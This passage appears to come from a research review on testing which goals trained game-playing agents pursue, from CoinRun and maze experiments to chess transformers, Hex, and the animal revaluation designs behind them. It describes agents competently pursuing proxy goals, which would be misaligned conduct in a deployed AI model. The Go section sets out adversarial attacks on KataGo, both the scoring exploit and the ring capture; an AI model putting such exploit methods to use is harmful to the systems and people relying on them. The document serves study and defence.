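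These results suggest that the original finding is less about colour as people understand it, since an agent that "prefers yellow to red" may be unable to see the red object. The replication also shows that results can depend heavily on the seed. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An experimenter who trained only that agent would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what agents usually learn from this training.

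### Preferences over many pairs of objects

A single choice between two objects reveals little about how an agent would choose between other objects. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested their agents on 276 pairs. They also asked what happens when an agent learns one goal and then another.

Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape. They gained 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. The 12 training objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (crosses, plusses, diamonds and rings). The researchers trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the black and red objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.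 They also trained agents in mazes that could contain a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward, which brought the total to 298 agents.

The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, for 24 objects in all. Each agent played 100 episodes with every possible pair. The researchers recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it ran out of time without reaching either.

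The training did not require an agent's choices to be consistent. An agent could have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. To check, Brown and Young gave every object a score, as chess organisations do for players, and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. The odds then multiply. If an agent chooses a cross over a ring at odds of 3 to 1, and a ring over a plus at 2 to 1, it should choose the cross over the plus at 6 to 1, or 86 per cent of the time.

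Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. They quote this figure in their analysis of the 108 agents trained without distractors, but their appendix gives it as an average over the full set. So an agent's choices among objects it had never had to choose between were mostly consistent. On average, however, the objects scored lower than reaching nothing, so this consistency doesn't mean that the agent favoured reaching all of them.

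Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Exceptions included an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. The general influence of shape is roughly the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem and the line. The two experiments used different networks, image sizes and colours, so the disagreement has no single obvious cause. Neither result supports a general rule about which feature an agent will treat as its goal.

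Agents often kept their early goals after later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two training goals shared a feature, agents learned to value that feature more and the new feature less than usual. For example, an agent that already pursued a red object of another shape came to value red more when its goal became a red cross, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the final preferences considerably.

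Brown and Young trained each sequence with only one seed. Because seeds mattered so much in the colour experiments, the patterns across many agents are more trustworthy than any single agent's preferences.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then asked whether they could predict an agent's preferences without testing it, using only a description of its training. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those instead. It works as follows:

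1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Give the simulated agent ten latent numbers, w, which all start at the same value. The agent's value for an object is v = φ · Sw, where S is a table that controls how fast each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another.
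3. Convert the value into a probability of reaching the object, p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). The 1 stands for reaching nothing.
4. Simulate a stage of training by changing w in small steps to increase p + τh(p), where p is the probability of reaching the training goal. The term h(p) is largest when p is one half, so τ controls how far the agent falls short of perfect pursuit.
5. If there is a second stage, repeat step 4 with the new goal, starting from the w that the first stage produced.
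6. Use the final values to predict how often the agent will reach each object in a test pair, or neither.
7. Compare the predictions with the real agents' choices, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error.

All 298 agents share the same S, τ and starting value, which amount to 57 adjustable numbers.

Without distractors, the simulated training continues until the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The current goal's features share the remaining increase. A simplified case shows why this produces the effects that Brown and Young observed. Suppose all values start at zero, all features have the same learning rate, features don't affect one another, and training stops when the goal's value is 2.

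| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the first stage, a red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. The second stage only needs to add 1 more, which is split equally between red and cross. Diamond keeps its value because the second stage gives the agent no reason to change it. A similar effect occurs in animal conditioning, where an animal learns little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the food.

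For an agent trained on a red cross, a blue cross is worth about 63 per cent as much as the training goal in the fitted model, and a red ring about 25 per cent, ignoring the small starting value. This matches the finding that shape, and crosses in particular, had more influence than colour.

Brown and Young measured prediction error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly.

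| Model | Error on all agents | Error on held-out training sequences | Error on two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

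The error barely increases for training sequences that the model wasn't fitted to, which is good evidence against overfitting. The model also predicts the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of pairs, again excluding near-ties, but this figure comes from the agents used to fit it. It falls to 79.03 per cent when the comparison leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object, so some of the model's success comes from predicting whether an agent will reach anything.

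Leaving out the earlier stage makes the predictions much worse, so an agent's history matters. Ignoring the order of the stages makes little difference overall. Brown and Young think that order effects exist but account for a small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture these effects fully.

The ten numbers describe behaviour, and these experiments don't show that the network contains anything corresponding to them. They also depend on the assumption that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. This suits objects defined by a colour and a shape, though it would suit a goal like "keys, but only while chests remain" much less well.

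### Paying for a detour

Recording which object an agent reaches first shows which one it prefers, but the agent may value the other one too. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level might have learned only to go right, or it might have learned to value both the end and the coin but prefer the end when they conflict. The second explanation is a real possibility because the coin slightly attracted the agent in the invisible-coin comparison.

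The detour test estimates how much the agent values each object. The experimenter places the coin a few steps off the agent's route to the end of the level, where the agent can collect it and still continue, then moves it further away in later levels. If the agent leaves its route to collect the coin, the coin has some value for it, and the distance at which it stops doing so indicates roughly how much. With several candidate goals, the experimenter can arrange them so that going to any one means a detour from the others, and see which ones the agent goes out of its way to reach.

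How much a ten-step detour reduces an agent's return depends on how the agent was trained. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a ten-step delay reduces the value of a later reward by about 1 per cent. In Brown and Young's mazes, ten steps subtracted a full point, as much as reaching the goal added. A short detour is therefore weak evidence of a strong preference in the first case and much better evidence in the second, assuming the agent learned how much extra steps reduce its return.

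The surplus keys in the keys-and-chests environment work as a detour test. The agent spent time collecting them even though they earned it nothing, so "it values keys" is a better description than "it values keys as a way of opening chests". But the agent also spent a lot of time chasing the pictures of keys in its inventory, which it could never pick up, probably because it couldn't distinguish them from keys in the maze. So a detour shows that something attracts the agent, but the experimenter still has to work out what the agent takes that thing to be.

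If the agent doesn't take a detour, its behavior is even harder to interpret. The agent may not value the coin, the coin may be too far away, or the agent may not have noticed it.

### Training on levels that expose the proxy

If a few levels with a displaced coin can change what an agent learns to pursue, it would be useful to find such levels automatically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* by training agents on the levels where their performance falls furthest short of what is possible.

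Levels differ in whether they can reveal that an agent is pursuing a proxy instead of the true goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. For the proxy "go to the corner", a maze with the cheese in its usual corner is non-distinguishing, while most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

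Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those levels, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training only approximates the optimum, and if it tolerates an error of 0.01, it may well stop at this agent. More generally, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerated error ε, some policy within ε of the best training average pursues the proxy perfectly after training. In a new setting where a share β of the levels are C-distinguishing, that policy falls more than βC short under the true goal.

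The alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level θ and the return of the agent's policy π:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′.

An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent is trained to minimise that regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese has moved, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels, even if they were originally rare. The second theorem shows that any policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on every possible mix of the available levels. This rules out serious goal misgeneralisation on these levels, provided the adversary is perfect and the reward is correct in the rare levels too.

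Actual methods only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared standard training with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random changes to the stored levels. The researchers used three grid games: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests.

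With standard training, agents in the corner game and in keys and chests pursued the proxy unless at least about 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. The share needed varies between games: about 1 per cent was enough in the dish game, and Langosco and colleagues needed 2 per cent in CoinRun. The agents that pursued the proxy still scored highly on it in the test levels, so they had kept their skills.

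All the regret-based methods worked in the corner game when just 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. In one set of runs, where the researchers calculated the best possible return in each level exactly, ACCEL produced agents that pursued the true goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing to begin with. When there were no distinguishing levels to begin with, it succeeded only if its random changes could create them.

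Outside such experiments, a method usually has to estimate the best possible return. One practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level. This estimate failed badly in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than standard training. The agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so its highest return there was low. Its estimated regret was therefore low too, as if it had nearly mastered those levels, and the adversary moved on to others.

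To map what some of the agents had learned, the researchers also placed the cheese in 122 different positions in a single maze. As the training method improved, or as distinguishing levels became more common, the agents reached the cheese in more of these positions. The change from "go to the corner" to "go to the cheese" was therefore gradual, and many of the intermediate agents would pass a test with the cheese in one position but fail with it in another.

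### Failing to see the target

Langosco and colleagues themselves point out that an agent might run past a moved coin because it doesn't recognise the coin in its new place. In training, every coin was next to a wall, so the network may have learned to detect the two together. An agent with this problem would behave the same as one whose goal isn't the coin, which makes failed recognition the main confound in experiments that move the target.

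To check whether an agent can see the moved object, the experimenter can look at the image the network receives, which is how Ramanauskas and Şimşek discovered the vanishing lines. The experimenter can also remove the proxy, so that the moved object is the only thing worth reaching. An agent that then goes straight to the object can evidently see it, but if the agent wanders, the test is inconclusive. Even reaching the object quickly isn't conclusive without a baseline, because some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents took only 38 steps on average to find invisible objects, compared with 96 for random movement. These agents had presumably learned some way of searching a maze.

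In the arcade game Pong, an agent can learn to track the wrong object. The player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues built agents whose decisions a person can follow. One component lists the objects on the screen and their positions, another calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and a decision tree uses these to choose an action. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

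This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of play, the vertical positions of the paddle and ball were 99.6 per cent correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be a more reliable guide to the ball's position.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible, though it kept playing. Ordinary neural networks trained on Pong and the interpretable agents both dropped to the level of random play, even with the ball still in view. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, had earlier marked the ball and both paddles as relevant for the neural networks, so the agents had seemed to be playing sensibly.

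Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment, but in the terms used for CoinRun, it looks more like a capability failure. Two explanations would produce the same score. The agent may have been trying to return the ball, using the other paddle only to locate it. Or it may have learned to keep level with the other paddle for its own sake, and had nothing to follow when that paddle was hidden.

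The researchers also built a version of Pong in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. This version could separate the two explanations if the experimenter recorded the paddle's path as well as the score. An agent that lined its paddle up neatly with the stationary opponent while the ball went past would be competently pursuing the wrong goal.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem in the interpretable agents simply by removing the opponent from the list of objects available to the agent and training the agent with the same game reward. The resulting agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

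## Changing the rules or the winning condition of a board game

Chess has no goal object, such as a coin, that an experimenter can move, so testing what a chess program is pursuing requires changing the game itself. The experimenter can change the starting position, the legal moves, or the winning condition. Only a new winning condition changes the intended objective. The other two changes mostly test whether the program's skill extends to unfamiliar situations. They are still useful as controls, because a program given a new winning condition may also play badly simply because the positions are unfamiliar.

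### What each change tests

One hypothetical chess player has the fixed goal of checkmating the enemy king and chooses moves that serve it. A second repeats, out of habit, moves that usually worked in similar-looking positions. A third is competent at ordinary chess but loses that competence when anything changes.

| Change | Fixed goal of checkmate | Memorised habits | Lost competence |
|---|---|---|---|
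| New starting position | Plans vary with the arrangement and still aim at checkmate | The usual opening moves, whether or not they suit the arrangement | Blunders from the start |
| New legal moves | Uses the new moves to reach checkmate, if it knows about them | Ignores the new moves | Blunders even where the old moves would be enough |
| New winning condition | Plays well for checkmate, even if checkmate now loses | The usual moves, wherever they lead | Plays well for neither the old win nor the new one |

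All three players may lose under a new winning condition, so the experimenter has to look at how they lose, as with the agents in the corridor. Even then, habits copied from a strong player will often lead to checkmate, so they will look like a goal until the position is unusual enough that they produce bad moves.

### A chess policy trained by imitation

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with about 270 million parameters to choose chess moves. It learned purely by imitation, without receiving rewards or playing games itself. Its training positions came from 10 million games on the website Lichess. In each position, the chess engine Stockfish 16 had spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move, and the network learned to predict the move with the highest score. The network was not trained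 directly to win, so if it has a goal of winning, it acquired that goal by copying an engine that plays to win.

The network receives a line of text that lists the pieces on the board, whose turn it is and a few details such as castling rights. It outputs a probability for each of 1,968 moves. The researchers chose the most probable move without filtering out illegal ones, to check whether the network had learned the rules.

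They removed about 2.5 million of the roughly 528 million training positions so that certain boards would be new to the network. Their four main kinds of unfamiliar board were:

- boards with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens;
- boards where a player has two bishops on squares of the same colour;
- Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank and otherwise keeps the usual aim;
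- Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still tries to checkmate Black, but Black wins by capturing every white piece.

The first two arise in ordinary chess only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. The researchers also built an extreme set of boards with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks.

They distinguished rule extrapolation (still making legal moves) from strategy adaptation (making good moves). They measured move quality by how often the network chose the same move as Stockfish 17, a newer version of the engine.

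| Boards | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) | Among Stockfish's top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Familiar positions from games | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

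The network's knowledge of the rules transferred to new boards much better than its strategy did. On boards with many knights and rooks, nine in ten of its moves were legal, but almost none matched Stockfish's first choice. In the unfamiliar puzzles, all four illegal moves involved a pinned piece, which can't move without exposing its own king. One was a queen move that would have been checkmate if the pin had allowed it. One example is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect from a player that keeps its goal but makes mistakes about the rules.

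Agreement with Stockfish fell from 56.3 per cent in familiar game positions to about 30 per cent in positions with extra pieces or matching bishops. It barely fell in the puzzles, probably because each puzzle has only one good move at each step. The top-ten figure for Chess960 is less impressive than it looks because a starting position offers at most 20 legal moves, and a random choice among 20 would be in the top ten half the time.

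### Playing Chess960

The aim in Chess960 is still checkmate, so weaker play there is a sign of habit or lost skill, not of a different goal. The network's opening moves look like habits. In 959 shuffled starting positions, it advanced its c-pawn or d-pawn two squares 695 times (72 per cent). Stockfish did so 28 per cent of the time and spread its choices over more of the board.

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. Counting a draw as half a win, the network scored 61 per cent in ordinary chess and 36 per cent in Chess960. A full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so poor openings can't directly explain the lower score. The positions that followed were presumably still unusual enough to make the network play worse.

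The network did not appear to play worse in Chess960 on Lichess, where its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on results, was 1571, compared with 1550 in fast ordinary games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents, like the network, rely on memorised patterns and so also play worse in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for a good move in either game. The two ratings also come from different groups of opponents. Humans were the opponents in 14 per cent of the network's ordinary games and 57 per cent of its Chess960 games. Its Chess960 rating, though higher, put it ahead of a smaller share of players.

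An earlier experiment found a much larger drop. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built the dataset that Mészáros and colleagues later used. Playing mainly against other programs, their 9-million-parameter transformer was rated 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960. A separate program listed the legal moves and the transformer estimated the chance of winning after each one, so illegal moves played no part in the drop.

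The drop in Chess960 is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the two ratings may not be on the same scale. The largest model that Ruoss and colleagues tested was rated 2299 against programs and 2895 against people in the same form of chess, a gap of 596 points. If the two ratings are on the same scale, the 515-point drop means that the weaker player would score about 5 per cent against the stronger.

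### Playing Horde

Horde comes closest to testing the goal, because Black has the usual army but a new winning condition. The network can also play White, which has the familiar winning condition but a very strange army, so White provides a rough control.

The opponents were five levels of Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that supports chess variants. The network won 15 per cent of its 500 games and finished last. Its moves were legal 94.7 per cent of the time as White and 97.2 per cent as Black. Mészáros and colleagues write that it won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, and they conclude that it plays better with the new aim than with the 36 pawns. However, their table of individual results shows only 45 wins as Black. The total for both colours is 76, which matches the overall score of 15 per cent.

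The comparison also has to account for Black's advantage at this level of play. Black won 613 of the 1,000 games the engines played against one another. The weakest engine, level 0, is therefore a useful baseline. The figures below count only wins against the four stronger engines.

| Player | Wins as White | Wins as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Chess network | 20 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Fairy-Stockfish level 0 | 11 of 200 | 54 of 200 |

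The network did at least as well as the weakest engine when playing White, but won fewer than half as many games as that engine when playing Black. So it was relatively weaker as Black, the side with the new winning condition, although the raw totals suggest the opposite. Illegal moves can't explain this, because the network made fewer of them as Black.

A fixed goal of checkmate would produce this result, since Black has no enemy king to attack, but so would memorised habits. Good players of ordinary chess attack the king because it wins, and a network that copied them might depend on patterns around a king that is missing here. The researchers point out that the network treats captures as advantageous when playing Black, but captures usually help in ordinary chess as well. A better test would start from positions where Black needs only to capture the last few pawns to win. A player still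 aiming for checkmate might move aimlessly, while one that had adapted would go after the pawns.

### Why a frozen policy can't adapt to an unannounced rule

As in a revaluation test, a network with fixed weights can adapt only to changes that appear in its input, and the chess network's input doesn't include the winning condition. Suppose the network gives checkmate in a position where it can do so in one move. If the experimenter then declares that checkmate loses, the network will receive the same text for that position and give checkmate again. A person who hadn't heard the announcement would do the same, and that wouldn't show that the person had no goal.

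Changing only the winning condition therefore reveals nothing new about what a policy of this kind does in any given position. The change is useful only if it leads to different positions. An opponent who is trying to get checkmated will play moves that no normal opponent would, and the policy's replies may help separate a goal from a habit. In Horde, the position at least shows that one side has no king, but nothing in training connected a missing king with a new aim.

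A policy can also fail to finish a won game for reasons unrelated to its goal. Ruoss and colleagues found that their models sometimes switched between winning plans and drew the game. The training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100 per cent, so checkmate in three moves scored no higher than checkmate in five. The models also had no record of their earlier moves, which made it hard to stick to a plan.

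A fairer test would include the winning condition in the input and train the policy on several conditions. The experimenter could then try a combination left out of training. If the policy adapted, this would be evidence that it uses information about winning to choose its moves.

### Swapping the winning condition in a program that searches

Some programs let researchers change part of the goal directly. AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network identifies promising moves and estimates who will win, and the search uses both to explore continuations. When a continuation reaches the end of the game, the program uses the result under the rules instead of the network's estimate.

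Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the details for a Go program of this type. From a position x, on its own turn, the search next explores the move c with the highest value of

V̄(c) + α · P(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c)).

V̄(c) is the average value of the positions explored so far after c. P(c) is the probability that the network gives to c, and N is the number of positions explored from a given point on. The constant α sets how strongly the search favours moves that have a high probability under the network and have been explored little. After a fixed number of rounds, the program usually plays the move it has explored most.

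An experimenter can reverse the scoring of finished games without changing the network, but most of the search's evaluations will still follow the old rule because they come from the network. Suppose the search has explored 100 positions after some move. Ten are finished games that lose under the new rule and count −1 each. The other 90 are unfinished, and the network values them at 0.8 each. The average is (90 × 0.8 − 10)/100 = 0.62, so the move looks good. The new scoring starts to outweigh the network's values only near the end of the game, when most continuations reach a result, and by then the position may be lost.

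Flipping the sign of the network's estimates wouldn't fully solve this. The network learned to predict results between two players who are both trying to win in the old way. When both are trying to avoid winning that way, a position that used to be good isn't necessarily equally bad. The network would also still suggest moves that help a player win in the old way. The skill and the goal are therefore only partly separable in such a program, even though the scoring rule is a separate piece of code.

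Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind with Hex in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. In Hex, each player places pieces to try to connect two opposite sides of the board. In Misère Hex, a player who connects their sides loses. They trained separate networks for Hex on five board sizes and for Misère Hex on an 11 × 11 board. They then put each network into a search that used the rules of another variant, and the network played 300 games against the one trained for that variant.

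Some networks played very well on a new board size. The network trained on 11 × 11 Hex won every game against the one trained on 13 × 13, although the latter had completed fewer rounds of training. None of the five Hex networks won a game of Misère Hex, and the Misère network did equally badly at ordinary Hex on every board.

The total failure fits a network that keeps steering the search towards the old win. It also fits a network that has become useless, since a random player would probably win no games against the specialist either. Testing against a weaker opponent would help distinguish the two. In a reversed game, a player that competently pursues the old aim should do worse than a random one, because achieving that aim now means losing. Recording how quickly the Hex network connects its own sides would also help.

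A smaller change to the winning condition reduced performance less. In Broken Line, a game about forming diagonal lines, networks trained to make lines of five and networks trained to make lines of six each scored close to 50 per cent at the other's game on a square board. A line of six contains a line of five, so pursuing the old goal still helps with the new one. Many of the games may also have been draws, which seem to count as half a win in these figures.

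The same experiments show that changing the moves can be enough to make a network play badly, even when the winning condition stays the same. In Breakthrough, each player tries to get a piece to the far side. A network trained on the 8 × 8 square board scored 77 per cent against the 10 × 10 specialist, but no more than 2.7 per cent on any hexagonal board, where different cells are neighbours and pieces move differently. The search used the new movement rules, so the failure came from the network's evaluations. A score of zero after a change of winning condition is therefore weak evidence about goals unless the experimenter has shown that the network still plays well after other changes of similar size.

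The Hex experiment seems to be the only published test that fully reverses the winning condition, and it involves search. No published test appears to have a trained policy play, without search, a game it should try to lose, such as losing chess, though one may exist.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) studied alternative rule sets in chess by training AlphaZero on each one. The results show that the training method can teach the new games, but not how a network trained on ordinary chess would play them or what goal it had learned, which the study wasn't designed to test. Retrained players could still be useful in a test of goals, because they show what good play under the new rules looks like.

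### Losing at Go

Attacks on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, show how easily an observer could mistake a gap in skill for a strange goal. Wang and colleagues trained opponents, called adversaries, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries learned to beat it even though they were so weak at Go in general that amateurs could beat them.

In Go, players place stones to surround territory and capture enemy stones, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Human players then agree which stones could not escape capture and remove them before counting. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules used for computer Go, the program mostly counts the board as it stands, so such a stone left inside the opponent's territory can reduce the opponent's score.

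One adversary secured a corner and scattered weak stones through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won when the points were counted. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo was well ahead by human scoring, so it may have been competently pursuing a win under human rules.

Wang and colleagues reject the explanation that KataGo was playing in a human style, because they had switched off its optional features for human-style play and it had trained on close variants of the match rules. Unlike the chess network, KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as input. These facts are a good answer to the claim that KataGo was playing a different game from its opponent, but they don't quite rule out a habit of passing when ahead that the network learned under other rules, since it trained on a mixture of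 rule sets. An experimenter could check by changing the scoring rule in the input, keeping the board the same, and seeing whether KataGo still passes.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games, and KataGo's general strength hardly changed.

The researchers trained a second adversary against this protected version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, so its wins don't rely on a dispute about scoring. It won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo explored 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play, and 72 per cent when KataGo explored 10 million. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from the game records and used it to beat a leading KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games.

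For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. If losing the stones were compatible with KataGo's goal, the estimate would have no reason to change at that point. KataGo appears to evaluate the capture as disastrous but to detect the threat too late, which is a gap in its skill.

The gap has been hard to close. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions of this kind. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47 per cent against an updated KataGo exploring 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the attack still worked after more rounds of defence. One won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 positions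 per move, and another won 56 per cent against the May 2024 network at 65,536.

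## Changing the reward and testing what follows

A frozen policy can't respond to a new winning condition if nothing in its input reveals it. Animal psychologists get around a similar problem by letting the animal learn about a change somewhere other than where it makes the choice they want to study. If the animal then chooses differently, it has probably combined two things it learned separately: what its action leads to, and what that outcome is now worth.

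### Spoiling the food away from the lever

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type for free. They then taught one group to dislike the food it had earned and a control group to dislike the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again without giving them any food. The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the control group.

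Withholding the food is essential to this test, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. If the lever had delivered the spoiled food, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now had a bad result, and almost any learner would eventually have stopped. The control group had also learned to dislike a food, and later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

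Rats sometimes keep pressing a lever after its reward has lost its value. The review *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) reports that this often happens in extensively trained animals. The usual explanation is habit, meaning the sight of the lever triggers pressing regardless of what pressing produces.

But the animal may also keep pressing because it hasn't yet learned that the food is bad. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which rats drank sugar solution and then became ill once. The rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test, though another researcher found that rats pressed less even without this step. Balleine and colleagues trained rats to get sugar by performing two actions in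 order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. A single illness reduced the second action but not the first. In a follow-up experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action too.

A game experiment needs the same check. Before concluding that an agent ignores a coin's new value, the experimenter should place the agent right next to a coin and see whether the agent still takes it.

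### Learning, revaluation and test

Researchers have turned the rat experiment into a three-phase design, and *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a simple version for people. In the learning phase, participants see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. In the revaluation phase, they start from the second picture of each sequence and discover a change. In the test, they choose between the first pictures of the two sequences, which they haven't seen since the learning phase.

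The change can be a reward revaluation, in which the two sequences swap rewards, or a transition revaluation, in which they swap their third pictures and each picture keeps its reward. Either change reverses which first picture is better, but different kinds of learner should detect different changes.

A learner with cached values stores one number for each option, the return that it has led to in the past. A planner stores a model of which state follows which and a separate record of rewards, and it works out the value of each option when it has to choose. The successor representation falls between them. It stores a table M, in which M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to state s′ after starting in s, with later visits discounted. The value of a state is then

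V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′), summed over all states s′.

This follows from the definition of value. If T holds the transition probabilities under the current policy, the values are R + γTR + γ²T²R + …, and *Reward Bases* factors out R to get (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R, where the bracketed sum is M. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that the table is compiled from the transition model but discards the individual transitions. For example, the table records that a door tends to lead to a certain room, but not which corridor connects them.

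### Two doors and two rooms

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. Door 1 leads through corridor 1 to room 1, which gives a reward of 10. Door 2 leads through corridor 2 to room 2, which gives a reward of 5. There are no other rewards, the episode ends in either room, and the discount factor γ is 1. After training, all three learners value the doors at 10 and 5 and choose door 1.

For reward revaluation, the experimenter empties room 1 and starts the agent in each corridor several times, so that it never passes a door. The cached-value learner updates its value for corridor 1 to 0, but its value for door 1 is still 10. The successor learner records that room 1 is now worth 0. Its table still has M(door 1, room 1) = 1, so door 1 is worth 1 × 0 = 0 and the learner switches to door 2. The planner also switches to door 2, which it works out by tracing the route.

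For transition revaluation, the experimenter starts again with agents that have had only the original training. The rooms keep their rewards, but corridor 1 now leads to room 2 and corridor 2 to room 1. Walking the corridors updates the successor learner's entries for the corridors but not those for the doors, so it still predicts that door 1 leads to room 1. Only the planner combines "door 1 leads to corridor 1" with "corridor 1 leads to room 2".

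| Learner | Values of doors 1 and 2 after room 1 drops to 0 | Choice | Values after the corridors swap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 10 and 5 | Door 1 (wrong) | 10 and 5 | Door 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | 0 and 5 | Door 2 | 10 and 5 | Door 1 (wrong) |
| Planning with a model | 0 and 5 | Door 2 | 5 and 10 | Door 2 |

A cached value combines rewards with the environment's dynamics, so the agent must relearn it when either changes. A successor-representation learner stores rewards separately, but its table of expected future states still depends on both the environment's layout and the agent's own past choices.

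Those past choices cause a further failure. Suppose corridor 2 also has a side room that was empty during training, so the trained agent never entered it. The experimenter now puts a reward of 20 there and lets the agent find it from the corridor. The planner switches to door 2, which is now worth 20. The successor learner has M(door 2, side room) = 0, so it still values door 2 at 5 and chooses door 1. Researchers call this test policy revaluation because the right response requires a different choice later on the route.

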